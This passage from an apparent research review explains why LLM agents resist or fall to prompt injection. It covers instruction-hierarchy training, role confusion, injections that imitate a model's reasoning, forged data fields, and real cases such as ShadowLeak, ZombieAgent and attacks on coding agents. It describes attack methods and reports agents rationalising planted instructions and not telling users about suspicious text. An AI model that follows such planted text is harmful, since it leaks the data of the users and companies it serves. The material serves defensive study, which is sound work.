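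R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Llama-70B also became less helpful, with utility falling by 7.8 and 3.5 points, while QwQ-32B's utility barely changed. The extra reasoning seems to have made at least two of the models more reluctant to share facts in general, including ones they should have shared. As in the tests by Wu and colleagues, the inserted "wait" phrases may be partly responsible, so a model that reasons for longer on its own might not become more cautious in the same way.

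In another experiment, software replaced the private facts in a model's finished reasoning trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. Privacy rose by 3.1 points on average and utility fell by 8.1. The facts in the trace therefore affected the answers of most models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B became no more private, apparently because they took the facts from the user's profile instead. Removing private data from traces would reduce the damage if the traces were exposed, but it could make the agent less useful.

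The researchers also prompted the standard models to write out their reasoning before answering. This raised privacy scores for six of the seven models on the questions, and for all five models tested on the web tasks, by 0.4 to 2.1 points on the latter. The models stayed the same, but the prompt for the questions also told them to replace private data with placeholders, and the prompt for the web tasks was designed to prevent leaks. Either instruction could have raised the scores without the reasoning.

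These experiments provide some evidence that reasoning itself affects careless disclosure and the contents of the trace, at least in 2025 models. They did not test whether reasoning changes how often an attacker gets an agent to send data out.

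## Why do some models resist injections better than others?

Training is the best-supported explanation. When OpenAI trained a small reasoning model to rank instructions by their source, the model resisted far more attacks, and its score on a graduate-level science test stayed the same. Experiments on the wording of attacks support two other explanations: models often identify the source of a text by its style, and they tend to carry out harmful requests that look like part of their assigned task. It is plausible that skilled agents are also better at completing an attacker's task, but researchers have hardly tested this directly.

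### Ranking instructions by source

Model developers teach models an instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions to follow when they conflict. In OpenAI's version, the company's system message ranks first, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's, and then anything in tool output.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule with sets. B is the set of responses that are still acceptable, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the i-th source. Starting with the highest-ranked source,

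Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The model obeys each source as far as it can without disobeying a higher-priority one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model can't satisfy both, so it ignores the user's request.

Taken literally, this rule doesn't cover every injection. A planted email that asks an assistant to forward bank details doesn't contradict the user's request for a summary, because the assistant could do both. The model also has to infer that the user wouldn't want the details forwarded.

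To train a model to follow the hierarchy, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks that put a rule, such as a ban on a certain word, in a high-ranking message and left a lower-ranking message blank. A second model wrote an attack in the blank, tried it on the model in training, and revised it based on the result. The model in training then answered the finished prompt several times. A short program checked each answer against the rule, and the training reinforced the answers that passed.

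The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so a failure usually means the model obeyed the wrong source. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. When the team left these tasks out, the trained model's average score for handling harmless requests dropped from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The table shows GPT-5-Mini, a small reasoning model, before and after this training.

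| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test, attacks resisted | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, attacks resisted | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1 | 71% | 66% |

This is a causal test because the two versions differ only in the extra training. The result also helps explain why GPQA science scores predicted resistance so poorly in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, since training can greatly change a model's resistance without changing that score.

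The 100% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks, and the gain on CyberSecEval 2 was small. The human attackers adapted, but they worked on the same types of task the model had trained on. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

Models from the same developer probably share much of their training, which would explain why a model's family predicts its resistance. But outsiders rarely know the full details of that training, so they can't tell, for example, which part of Anthropic's training makes Claude models resistant.

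Resistance can also change between generations of the same model family. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this gap is selection bias, because the collection includes attacks that had already succeeded against the older model.

Training a model against injections does not guarantee that it will resist new ones. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a method for fine-tuning models to resist injections, on an agent with tools. Attacks that presented leaking data as a routine technical step still succeeded in 32.5% of trials.

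The choice of training examples may matter too. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) adds examples of conflicts between goals, which earlier training sets lacked. An injection creates a similar conflict when the attacker's goal competes with the user's. Two models trained on these examples followed the instruction hierarchy better on four benchmarks with conflicts they hadn't seen in training, and they scored about the same as before on ordinary tasks.

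### Teaching a model what to reason about

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to reason about how its instructions relate and which ranks higher before it starts the task. To create training data, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompt. The training covers only conflicts between system prompts and user prompts, not text planted in tool output.

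*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the content of reasoning matters. The researchers first checked whether a model registers an injection at all. They trained a probe, like those in Anthropic's safeguards, to tell from the model's internal activity (its hidden states) whether the latest tool result contained an injection.

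Across eight open models, the probes ranked an injected case above a clean one 93% to 98% of the time, on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were not in their training data. Similar probes worked nearly as well on two models that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

The models still followed many of the injections. Dong and colleagues examined the reasoning traces and found two main kinds of failure. Either the reasoning never mentioned the risk, or it identified the risk but this didn't affect the model's next action.

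The team then changed the model's reasoning by having software write the first lines of its reasoning trace at every step. These lines told the model to look for injected instructions. The team compared this with SafePath, an existing method that also adds an opening at every step, but about safety in general. The table gives attack success rates on difficult AgentDojo cases.

| Model | No added reasoning | About safety in general | About injections |
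|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 42.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 33.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 20.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Directing the reasoning at injections helped three of the four models much more than a general reminder did. In the fourth, Qwen3.5-27B, the general reminder already removed most of the risk. This is causal evidence that what a model reasons about affects how well it resists injections. It may also explain why thinking mode has mixed effects, since turning it on lets a model reason but doesn't make it check where an instruction came from.

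The constant checking lowered Qwen3-8B's completion rate on clean tasks from 65.6% to 54.3%. When the software added the reasoning only after the probe detected an injection, the model completed 69.1% of clean tasks and attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time.

Models can gain some protection without added reasoning. A short reminder after each tool result cut attack success to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B but left it at 18.2% on Qwen3-8B. The comparison used AgentDojo's existing attacks, and an attacker who knew about the reminder might find a way around it.

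### Judging the speaker by style

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes two errors that can let an injection succeed. A model may mistake untrusted content for a genuine instruction, or let that content override a higher-ranking source. If models often make the first error, learning the correct ranking won't be enough to prevent injections.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that a model doesn't reliably use the markers that separate the user's words, tool output and its own reasoning. It infers each passage's role from cues such as style, so it can treat a command in a web page as the user's if the command is written the way a user would write it.

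To test this, they wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles and trained a probe to identify the role from the model's hidden states. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probe to messages from real users that were marked as tool output. On average, the probe still assigned user text a probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model. It never assigned tool output a probability above 20%.

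Like style, a plain statement that the user wrote the next passage can mislead a model, making the passage register as user text. For system prompts, position matters most. Text near the start of the context registers as system text, and adding system markers later in the context made no difference.

Ye and colleagues also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a file, using the same planted command with 212 different introductions. The command succeeded 2% of the time when it registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. Role confusion therefore predicted success, but some introductions may also have been more persuasive for other reasons.

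The probing covered four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models. Dong and colleagues' results do not contradict it, because a model can detect a command in a tool result and still give it the same authority as a command from the user.

### Imitating the model's own reasoning

A reasoning model has to rely on its own reasoning because later steps build on earlier conclusions. If it identifies that reasoning by style, an attacker can imitate the style to make the model rely on injected text in the same way.

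Ye and colleagues tested agents that had access to a file of secrets and were asked to summarise a web page. When the page contained an ordinary injection, most of the models sent out the file in 0% to 2% of attempts, though one small model did so in 26%. When the page also contained fabricated reasoning in the model's style, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%.

Two further experiments, on jailbreaks, help explain why. Fabricated reasoning with an absurd justification succeeded about as often as reasoning with a plausible one (60% and 63%), so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. When another model rephrased the fabricated reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the target model's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

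The rephrasing experiment tests the causal effect of style. It gives less direct evidence about what happens inside the model, because Ye and colleagues changed the text rather than the model's internal representation of it. However, the rephrased text scored much lower on the probe for similarity to the model's reasoning, which fits their explanation.

In the Arena, where most models had thinking off, fake reasoning was only slightly more successful than the next two attack styles. It succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 4.1% and 4.0% for those styles and about 3.2% for all attempts.

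*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on two large open reasoning models. The agent had to summarise a business document containing planted text intended either to give an outsider remote access to the machine or to insert a backdoor (a hidden way in) into a code repository. Each cell gives the attack success rate with tags that label the planted text as reasoning, then without them, over 50 runs each.

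| Target | Style of the planted text | Remote access | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Its own reasoning | 42% / 8% | 50% / 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM-5.2's reasoning | 20% / 6% | 14% / 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Its own reasoning | 16% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Either | Ordinary instructions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Injections that imitated a model's reasoning worked where ordinary instructions never did, and MiniMax-M2.5 was most vulnerable to imitations of its own style. But the two kinds of injection differed in content as well as style. The ordinary instructions presented the task as a hidden exercise, while the imitations came from reasoning traces that the models had written while planning the task.

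The agents usually warned the user about suspicious text when it contained ordinary instructions. When it contained the tagged imitations, their final answers did not mention the suspicious text in 68% to 100% of runs, including runs where the attack failed.

The strong effect of tags seems to conflict with the claim that style overrides markers. In a separate test by Illendula and colleagues, tags raised the success rate of direct attacks from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Both findings can be true if models treat attacker-written tags as one more cue about who is speaking. The weight given to that cue seems to vary between models.

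### When the attack looks like part of the job

A model can also fail because nothing in the request looks wrong. Rahman and Kim wrote eight versions of an openly worded attack that had failed on GPT-4o, all aimed at the same leak. Two versions that presented the secret as a technical value the task required succeeded in all 20 trials. Three, including the plain version, never succeeded.

Because the goal stayed the same, this test isolates the causal effect of wording. The gap between open and disguised attacks appeared in five of the six models tested, but each model was vulnerable to different wordings. One version always worked on GPT-4o but never on GPT-4o-mini, while another worked 85% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but never on GPT-4o.

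Rahman and Kim also wrote 13 new pages with different pretexts, but none worked on GPT-4o in 130 trials. When they kept the text of an effective page and changed only the name of the field and its short justification, neutral technical names worked in 10 of 40 trials, while names that suggested a password or access key never worked. GPT-4o's resistance may therefore depend partly on familiar warning words.

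Some agents rationalise the injections they follow. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) searched hijacked runs of Qwen-2.5-14B, a standard model, for telltale phrases. The agent complied without visible hesitation in about two thirds of these runs. In 10.9% it rationalised the injection, for example by treating it as part of the user's task, and in about 6% it voiced suspicion but complied anyway.

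More deliberation may not fix this. An agent that reasons about how to finish a task will look for the required steps, and if a planted step appears to be required, the sensible conclusion is to carry it out. Thinking longer about how to finish the task is likely to lead to the same conclusion. To catch the attack, the agent has to check whether the user or developer asked for the step or whether it came from the page.

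Rahman and Kim found that a separate detector, asked only whether a page contained an injection, caught every disguised attack with no false alarms. A policy that forbade sending the secret "in any form" also reduced the attacks' success rate on GPT-4o from 31.9% to 0%. The rate was 48.8% under a policy that listed specific forbidden behaviours but lacked that phrase. A model can therefore resist disguised attacks when its instructions tell it to check for injections or state the rule broadly enough.

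The idea that deliberation fails against plausible requests is still conjecture. Rahman and Kim's six models were all standard ones, and nobody has run these attacks on a model with thinking on and off. GPT-5 tended to treat planted instructions as prerequisites in INFUSE, and extra effort helped GPT-5.6-Terra only slightly. Both results fit the idea, but neither isolates the cause.

### Sound reasoning from false facts

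An attacker can mislead an agent with false information, without giving it an instruction. Suppose a user asks her assistant to pay the invoice that her colleague Alice sent. A stranger sends an email whose body includes text formatted to look like a second email, sent by Alice, with an invoice that lists the stranger's account number. The assistant mistakes this text for a real message from Alice, reasons correctly from that false premise, and pays the stranger.

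Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. Let M be the model's output, I its instructions, T the trusted data (such as a sender's name supplied by the mail system), U the untrusted data (such as the body of an email) and A the attacker's text. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were an instruction:

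M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

In a data injection, it behaves as if the text were trusted data:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

The attack works because punctuation separates the trusted fields from the untrusted ones, and a language model doesn't read punctuation by strict rules. It often mistakes the attacker's imitation for real structure, even when the attacker uses the wrong characters. Ordinary software, which does follow strict rules, treats the imitation as plain text.

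Choi and colleagues tested six models on structured records, such as emails and calendar entries, and on web pages.

| Model | Structured records | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the Arena, but about a third of the forgeries fooled it, and a similar share fooled Gemini 3 Pro. Training a model to ignore planted instructions apparently gives it little protection against planted facts. Several defences designed for agents also gave little protection against planted facts. Ordinary injections succeeded against them at most 0.7% of the time, while data injections succeeded up to 50% of the time.

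Reading the agent's reasoning may not help the user either. In one attack on three commercial coding agents, a stranger proposes a change to a software project. The description includes a forged record of a code check that found nothing harmful. The agent treats this as a check it ran itself and recommends accepting the change. It asks the user for approval first, but its explanation sounds sensible and describes the check as if it had happened.

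One defence adds random characters to the names of trusted fields so that an attacker can't copy them. On structured records, this cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 3%. The rate stayed that low even when the attacker guessed the characters, so much of the protection may have come from the accompanying instruction to trust only fields with the right ending. On web pages, a correct guess brought the success rate back up to between 60% and 100%.

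These experiments show that forged structure causes the errors, but they don't compare models with thinking on and off, so it is unknown how much reasoning helps against false facts. A careful agent could still notice a contradiction or look up the original record. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, and that as of July 2026 the researchers knew of no fix. The outlet found no public reports of attackers using the technique.

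### Skill that serves the attacker

An agent that is good at long tasks can use the same skill on an attacker's behalf. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that split a harmful goal into incomplete pieces that the agent has to put together. These attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time on average across seven models, compared with 32.8% for a similar attack that stated the goal outright.

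This shows that agents can assemble a harmful goal, but not that greater ability makes them more vulnerable. The divided attack may succeed mainly because no single piece looks dangerous. To test whether ability is the cause, researchers would have to vary a model's ability while keeping its security training the same.

Greater ability can also help a model recognise an attack. Rahman and Kim's openly worded attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time against the small Llama 3.1 8B, 10.0% against GPT-4o-mini and never against GPT-4o. These models also differ in training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability either.

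A weak model may also look safe because it can't finish the attacker's task, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's results in INFUSE suggested. In Illendula and colleagues' experiment, text in GLM-5.2's own style got it to open remote access in 16% of runs, but it never completed the backdoor, which takes more steps. MiniMax-M2.5, which is less than a third of its size, completed the backdoor in half of its runs, so the number of steps alone can't explain GLM-5.2's failures. The success rates don't show whether GLM-5.2 refused or tried and failed.

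## Why can attacks succeed without insider knowledge?

An attacker can often succeed without knowing how a system is built because the agent works out the details for her. An agent that answers questions about a database must be able to find the right table and write the right command. If it treats a planted request as part of its job, it uses the same abilities to carry it out. The attacker only has to describe what she wants and where to send it.

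An outside attacker still has to know or guess something about the system. In some tests, detailed knowledge of the system made an attack many times more likely to succeed, and outsiders who broke into ChatGPT had studied it first.

### How much an attacker might know

An attacker knows at least a product's public description. If a company advertises an assistant that reads email and browses the web, anyone can guess that it can access private messages and contact outside websites.

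The outsider in OMNI-LEAK, the simulated company where an attacker tries to steal social security numbers, needed slightly more. Naik and colleagues gave her no table names or commands, but in her planted text she explicitly asked for social security numbers and gave an email address to send them to. She therefore had to guess that the company stored such numbers and that its assistant could send email. Both guesses are sensible for a personnel system, but the experiment didn't measure how often an outsider would guess correctly.

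An attacker can use her own account to question a product and practise attacks on it. Researchers at the security company Radware did this with ChatGPT before the attacks described in Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) and *ZombieAgent* (2026). Developers also ship agents with default settings that anyone can study. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports attacks on three coding agents running on their default settings.

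Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena knew the most about their target's task. They saw the whole conversation and the exact tool call they had to make the agent produce, but not the full tool definitions or the model's name. Dziemian and colleagues note that a real attacker would need to discover details such as email IDs and tool names.

| What the attacker knows | Example | What she lacks |
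|---|---|---|
| The product's public description | Radware's first attempts on ChatGPT | The names of the agent's tools |
| Correct guesses about the data and a way to send it out | OMNI-LEAK without the schema | Table names and commands |
| What she learns from her own account | ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent | The contents of the victim's inbox |
| The default settings | Coding agents in public repositories | Any settings the operator has changed |
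| The schema and the exact command | OMNI-LEAK with the schema | Control over when a privileged user's question retrieves her text |
| The whole conversation and the exact tool call | The Arena | Full tool definitions and the model's name |

The order is only approximate. Arena participants knew far more about the task than a ChatGPT user attacking a stranger's inbox, though that user at least knows which product she is attacking.

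### The agent does the attacker's research

In a classical database injection, the attacker has to write a fragment of SQL, the database's language, which the website pastes into its own command. The fragment has to fit that command and contain the exact names of the tables and columns she wants. A wrong name usually produces an error instead of data. She can discover the names by trial and error, and software can automate this, but it often takes many requests and a website whose responses reveal something useful.

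OMNI-LEAK's database agent looks up the database's structure itself. It has four tools, which list the tables, show a table's structure with some sample rows, check a command for mistakes, and run the command. Its system prompt instructs it to start every job by looking at the tables. When a command fails, the agent receives the error message and tries again.

This setup lets staff ask questions without knowing any SQL. An attacker who asks for social security numbers benefits from the same design.

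| What the theft requires | Classical database injection | Injection into OMNI-LEAK's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the private table and column | The attacker discovers or guesses the names | The database agent looks them up |
| Writing a valid command | The attacker writes it | The database agent writes and corrects it |
| Getting the data out | The attacker usually reads it in the website's response | The orchestrator chooses the email agent |

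The attacker doesn't need to know that a separate email agent exists. She includes an address in her planted text, and the orchestrator selects the agent that sends the message.

An attack is less reliable when the attacker leaves the details to an agent. A correct SQL injection works every time until someone fixes the website, whereas an agent may ignore a planted request or make a mistake. Even GPT-4.1 mini, the model that leaked most often in the email test, did so in only about one run in seven when the attacker didn't have the schema.

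### Attacks that beat the strongest model often beat the others

An outsider may not know which model an agent runs on, but an attack developed against one model can transfer to another. Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks they had collected from the Arena on all 13 models from the competition and two more, and sorted the results by the model each attack had originally beaten.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
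|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Above 10% on every model except Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models | 0% |

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Opus 4.5 ran with thinking off, but the attacks that beat it also worked on the three competition models that had thinking on, so thinking didn't reliably protect those three from these attacks.

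Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting some general weakness in how models follow instructions. But attackers defeated Opus 4.5 in only a minority of scenarios, and a simpler explanation may be that those scenarios were the easiest to attack on any model. Comparing attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations.

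Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks appear to transfer more easily. Only 44 attacks in the collection had beaten Opus 4.5, so the lowest transfer rate, 44%, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

An attacker who doesn't know which model her target uses would do best to practise on the most resistant model she can access. This takes more work, because attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded about one seventeenth as often as attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. She would find attacks sooner on a weak model, but they probably wouldn't work on a strong one. Fewer than 2% of the collected attacks that had beaten other models worked on Opus 4.5.

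### One family of attacks worked in 21 scenarios

Some attacks needed only small changes to work in a new situation. Dziemian and colleagues used software to compare the meaning of the successful attacks and grouped those that were nearly identical. They found five groups that had each worked in at least three scenarios.

| Family | General idea | Scenarios | Models | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
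| Holodeck | Pretends that the agent is in a simulation | 21 | 9 | 63 |
| Protocol override | Imitates a formal document with new rules | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Visual ruleset injection | Uses formatting to make rules look important | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Alignment matrix | Assigns the agent a false ethical mode | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Context hijacking | Starts with harmless content | 3 | 9 | 19 |

The Holodeck family of attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 of the 13 models. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in it. Three other families came from one person each, and nine people contributed to the remaining family.

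These counts exclude failed attempts, so they can't be used to work out how often each family failed. Attempts that presented the task as a simulation, a game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts in the competition. The Holodeck attacks may therefore have worked in many places, but not very often in any of them.

The participants also had to add the harmful action for each scenario, which they had learned from the Arena. A reusable template gives an attacker a way to persuade the agent, but she still needs to know or guess what to ask for.

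These attack families may work less well on newer models, because Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that had succeeded against their models, and developers can use those attacks for training.

### How long it takes to leak once in 500 queries

An attacker who plants instructions in a database doesn't have to repeat the attack. Each time a privileged user's question retrieves them, the agent may follow them.

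Naik and colleagues give the example of a company with 100 staff whose assistant leaks once in every 500 queries. If each person asks one question a day,

average wait = 500 queries ÷ 100 queries a day = 5 days

The actual wait could be shorter or longer. By the formula for repeated attempts, the probability of at least one leak within n days is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^(100n)

| Days | Queries | Chance of at least one leak |
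|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 18% |
| 5 | 500 | 63% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 86% |
| 15 | 1,500 | 95% |

With a leakier model, one that leaks once in every seven queries, the same company would have about 14 leaks a day.

The calculation assumes that every query comes from a privileged user and retrieves the planted text. If only one query in 20 does both, the average wait rises from 5 days to 100.

Attacks with an average success rate of one in 500 can also differ widely in how often they work. For example, if one of an attacker's ten attacks works once in 50 queries and the other nine never work, the average across all ten is one in 500. She succeeds only if she plants the one that works, which takes half a day on average.

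The rate is uncertain too. In OMNI-LEAK's copying test without the schema, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each leaked once in 500 queries on one of the databases. That result is consistent with a true rate from about one in 90 to one in 20,000. For the company with 100 staff, the average time before a leak would be between one day and more than six months.

Someone may also notice the attack before it succeeds. In the 500 email runs that included o4-mini's only leak, the model failed to answer 47 of the harmless questions correctly. A user who looked into one of those failures might have found the planted text.

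### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

ShadowLeak was an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users could connect the agent to their Gmail. Radware's researchers wanted to send a user an email that would make the agent find personal details elsewhere in the inbox and pass them to the researchers' website.

The first attempts by Radware's researchers failed. The agent recognised an openly worded request as malicious and also rejected requests disguised as the user's own. The researchers then asked the agent what it could do and learned that one of its tools could open web pages directly. Radware credits the agent's reasoning with catching an early attack, but ChatGPT also displayed parts of its reasoning, which the researchers used to improve later attempts.

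After several more revisions, the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't report how many tests it ran. In the demonstration, it stole a name and home address, and Radware says the same method would work with other connected services, such as Google Drive and Microsoft Teams.

The software around the model made the theft easier. OpenAI restricted which websites ChatGPT could load images from, but Radware found no similar limit on the pages that Deep Research could open. The agent also sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network couldn't have detected the theft. Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* also reports the fix.

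Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes a new OpenAI protection that let ChatGPT open a web address only exactly as it had received it, so it couldn't add stolen data to the address. Zvika Babo, one of the ShadowLeak researchers, got around this with an attack called ZombieAgent. He supplied a set of complete addresses, and ChatGPT followed the rule but leaked the data through its choice of which ones to open.

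ZombieAgent could steal data from connected services such as Outlook and GitHub, and from the user's chat history and stored memories. An attacker could also use a malicious file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so that the theft continued in later conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by stopping ChatGPT from using memory after a connected service in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and then the service. Babo reported the problems on 26 September 2025, and Radware and SecurityWeek both date the fix to 16 December.

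Both attacks required the model to follow the planted request and the software to let the data out. A list of approved websites would probably have stopped both, although the attack on Claude Cowork got data out through an approved site.

An attacker can also learn about the victim during the attack. The Hacker News describes Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot discovered by the security company Varonis. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that contained instructions for Copilot. Copilot then fetched more instructions from the attacker's server, which could base each new question on the previous answers. Copilot's safeguards against leaks checked only the first request. Microsoft has fixed the problem, which didn't affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

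These cases show that outsiders can succeed, but not how often, because security companies usually publish the attacks that work. Radware also sells protection for AI agents, but OpenAI fixed both problems, which supports Radware's claim that they were real.

### Coding agents in public repositories

Many software projects use agents to read bug reports and proposed changes automatically. If the project is public, anyone can submit text for the agent to read. Elad Meged of the security company Novee used this to attack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

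In *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Witts (2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the companies' own repositories while the agents ran in their default configurations. The secrets came from the automated systems that build, test and release software. Someone with such credentials may be able to tamper with a program before users install it.

Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism. The flaws were in the harness, the software that approves the model's commands, runs them and handles their output. For example, a harness may approve a command because it only reads information, then publish the output by default. Each decision seems reasonable alone, but together they can make a secret public.

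The details differed between the three products. Anthropic's system leaked secrets in this way. Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction set by its operator. Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, a copy of Google's security advisory, says the program also automatically trusted the settings in a project's folder when it ran unattended. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a job could leave files that the next stage treated as trusted.

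Google's April 2026 advisory gives the problem the maximum severity score of 10.0 (OSV, *Gemini CLI*, 2026). Google changed how the program decides which folders to trust. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that all three companies released mitigations, but that organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

Anthropic fixed several rounds of Meged's findings and paid him for them. He said each patch closed the specific hole but also showed him where the new boundary was, so he knew where to look next. An outsider can therefore learn about a system from its patches as well as its settings.

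A model that reasons well may not prevent this kind of theft. If each command looks harmless, the model has little reason to refuse it, and its context may not show that the harness will publish the result.

### When inside knowledge helps

Inside knowledge made the biggest difference in a simpler version of OMNI-LEAK, which had a database agent but no orchestrator or email agent. The attacker wanted the agent to copy the social security numbers into the public table. Each cell gives the range of E, the average number of queries per leak, across the three databases.

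| Model | With schema | Without schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6–7 | 12–42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3–4 | 23–39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10–12 | 167–250 |
| o4-mini | 42–84 | 250 to no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10–15 | No leaks |

The attack succeeded about 18 times as often against GPT-4.1 with the schema as without it. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded in about one run in 12 with the schema and in none of 1,500 runs without it. Hiding the schema made much less difference in the email test.

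Naik and colleagues don't explain why insider knowledge mattered more here. To copy the numbers, the agent has to change the database as well as read it, so a ready-made command may save it more work. The command could also make the planted text look like a routine technical step. In that case, some of the extra success would come from the command's wording rather than the knowledge it contains.

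Attackers also benefit from knowing what kind of agent they are targeting. The Arena tested attacks on coding agents, agents that used other tools, and agents that operated a computer screen. Only one strategy was among the three most successful in more than one of these settings.

Even a plausible guess at the wording can fail, as all 13 of Rahman and Kim's new pretexts did on GPT-4o.

An outsider would also learn less from a company's private assistant than from ChatGPT, because she couldn't question it about its tools or read its reasoning. If a planted email failed, she might never find out why. None of these studies measured how much these limits would lower her chances of success.
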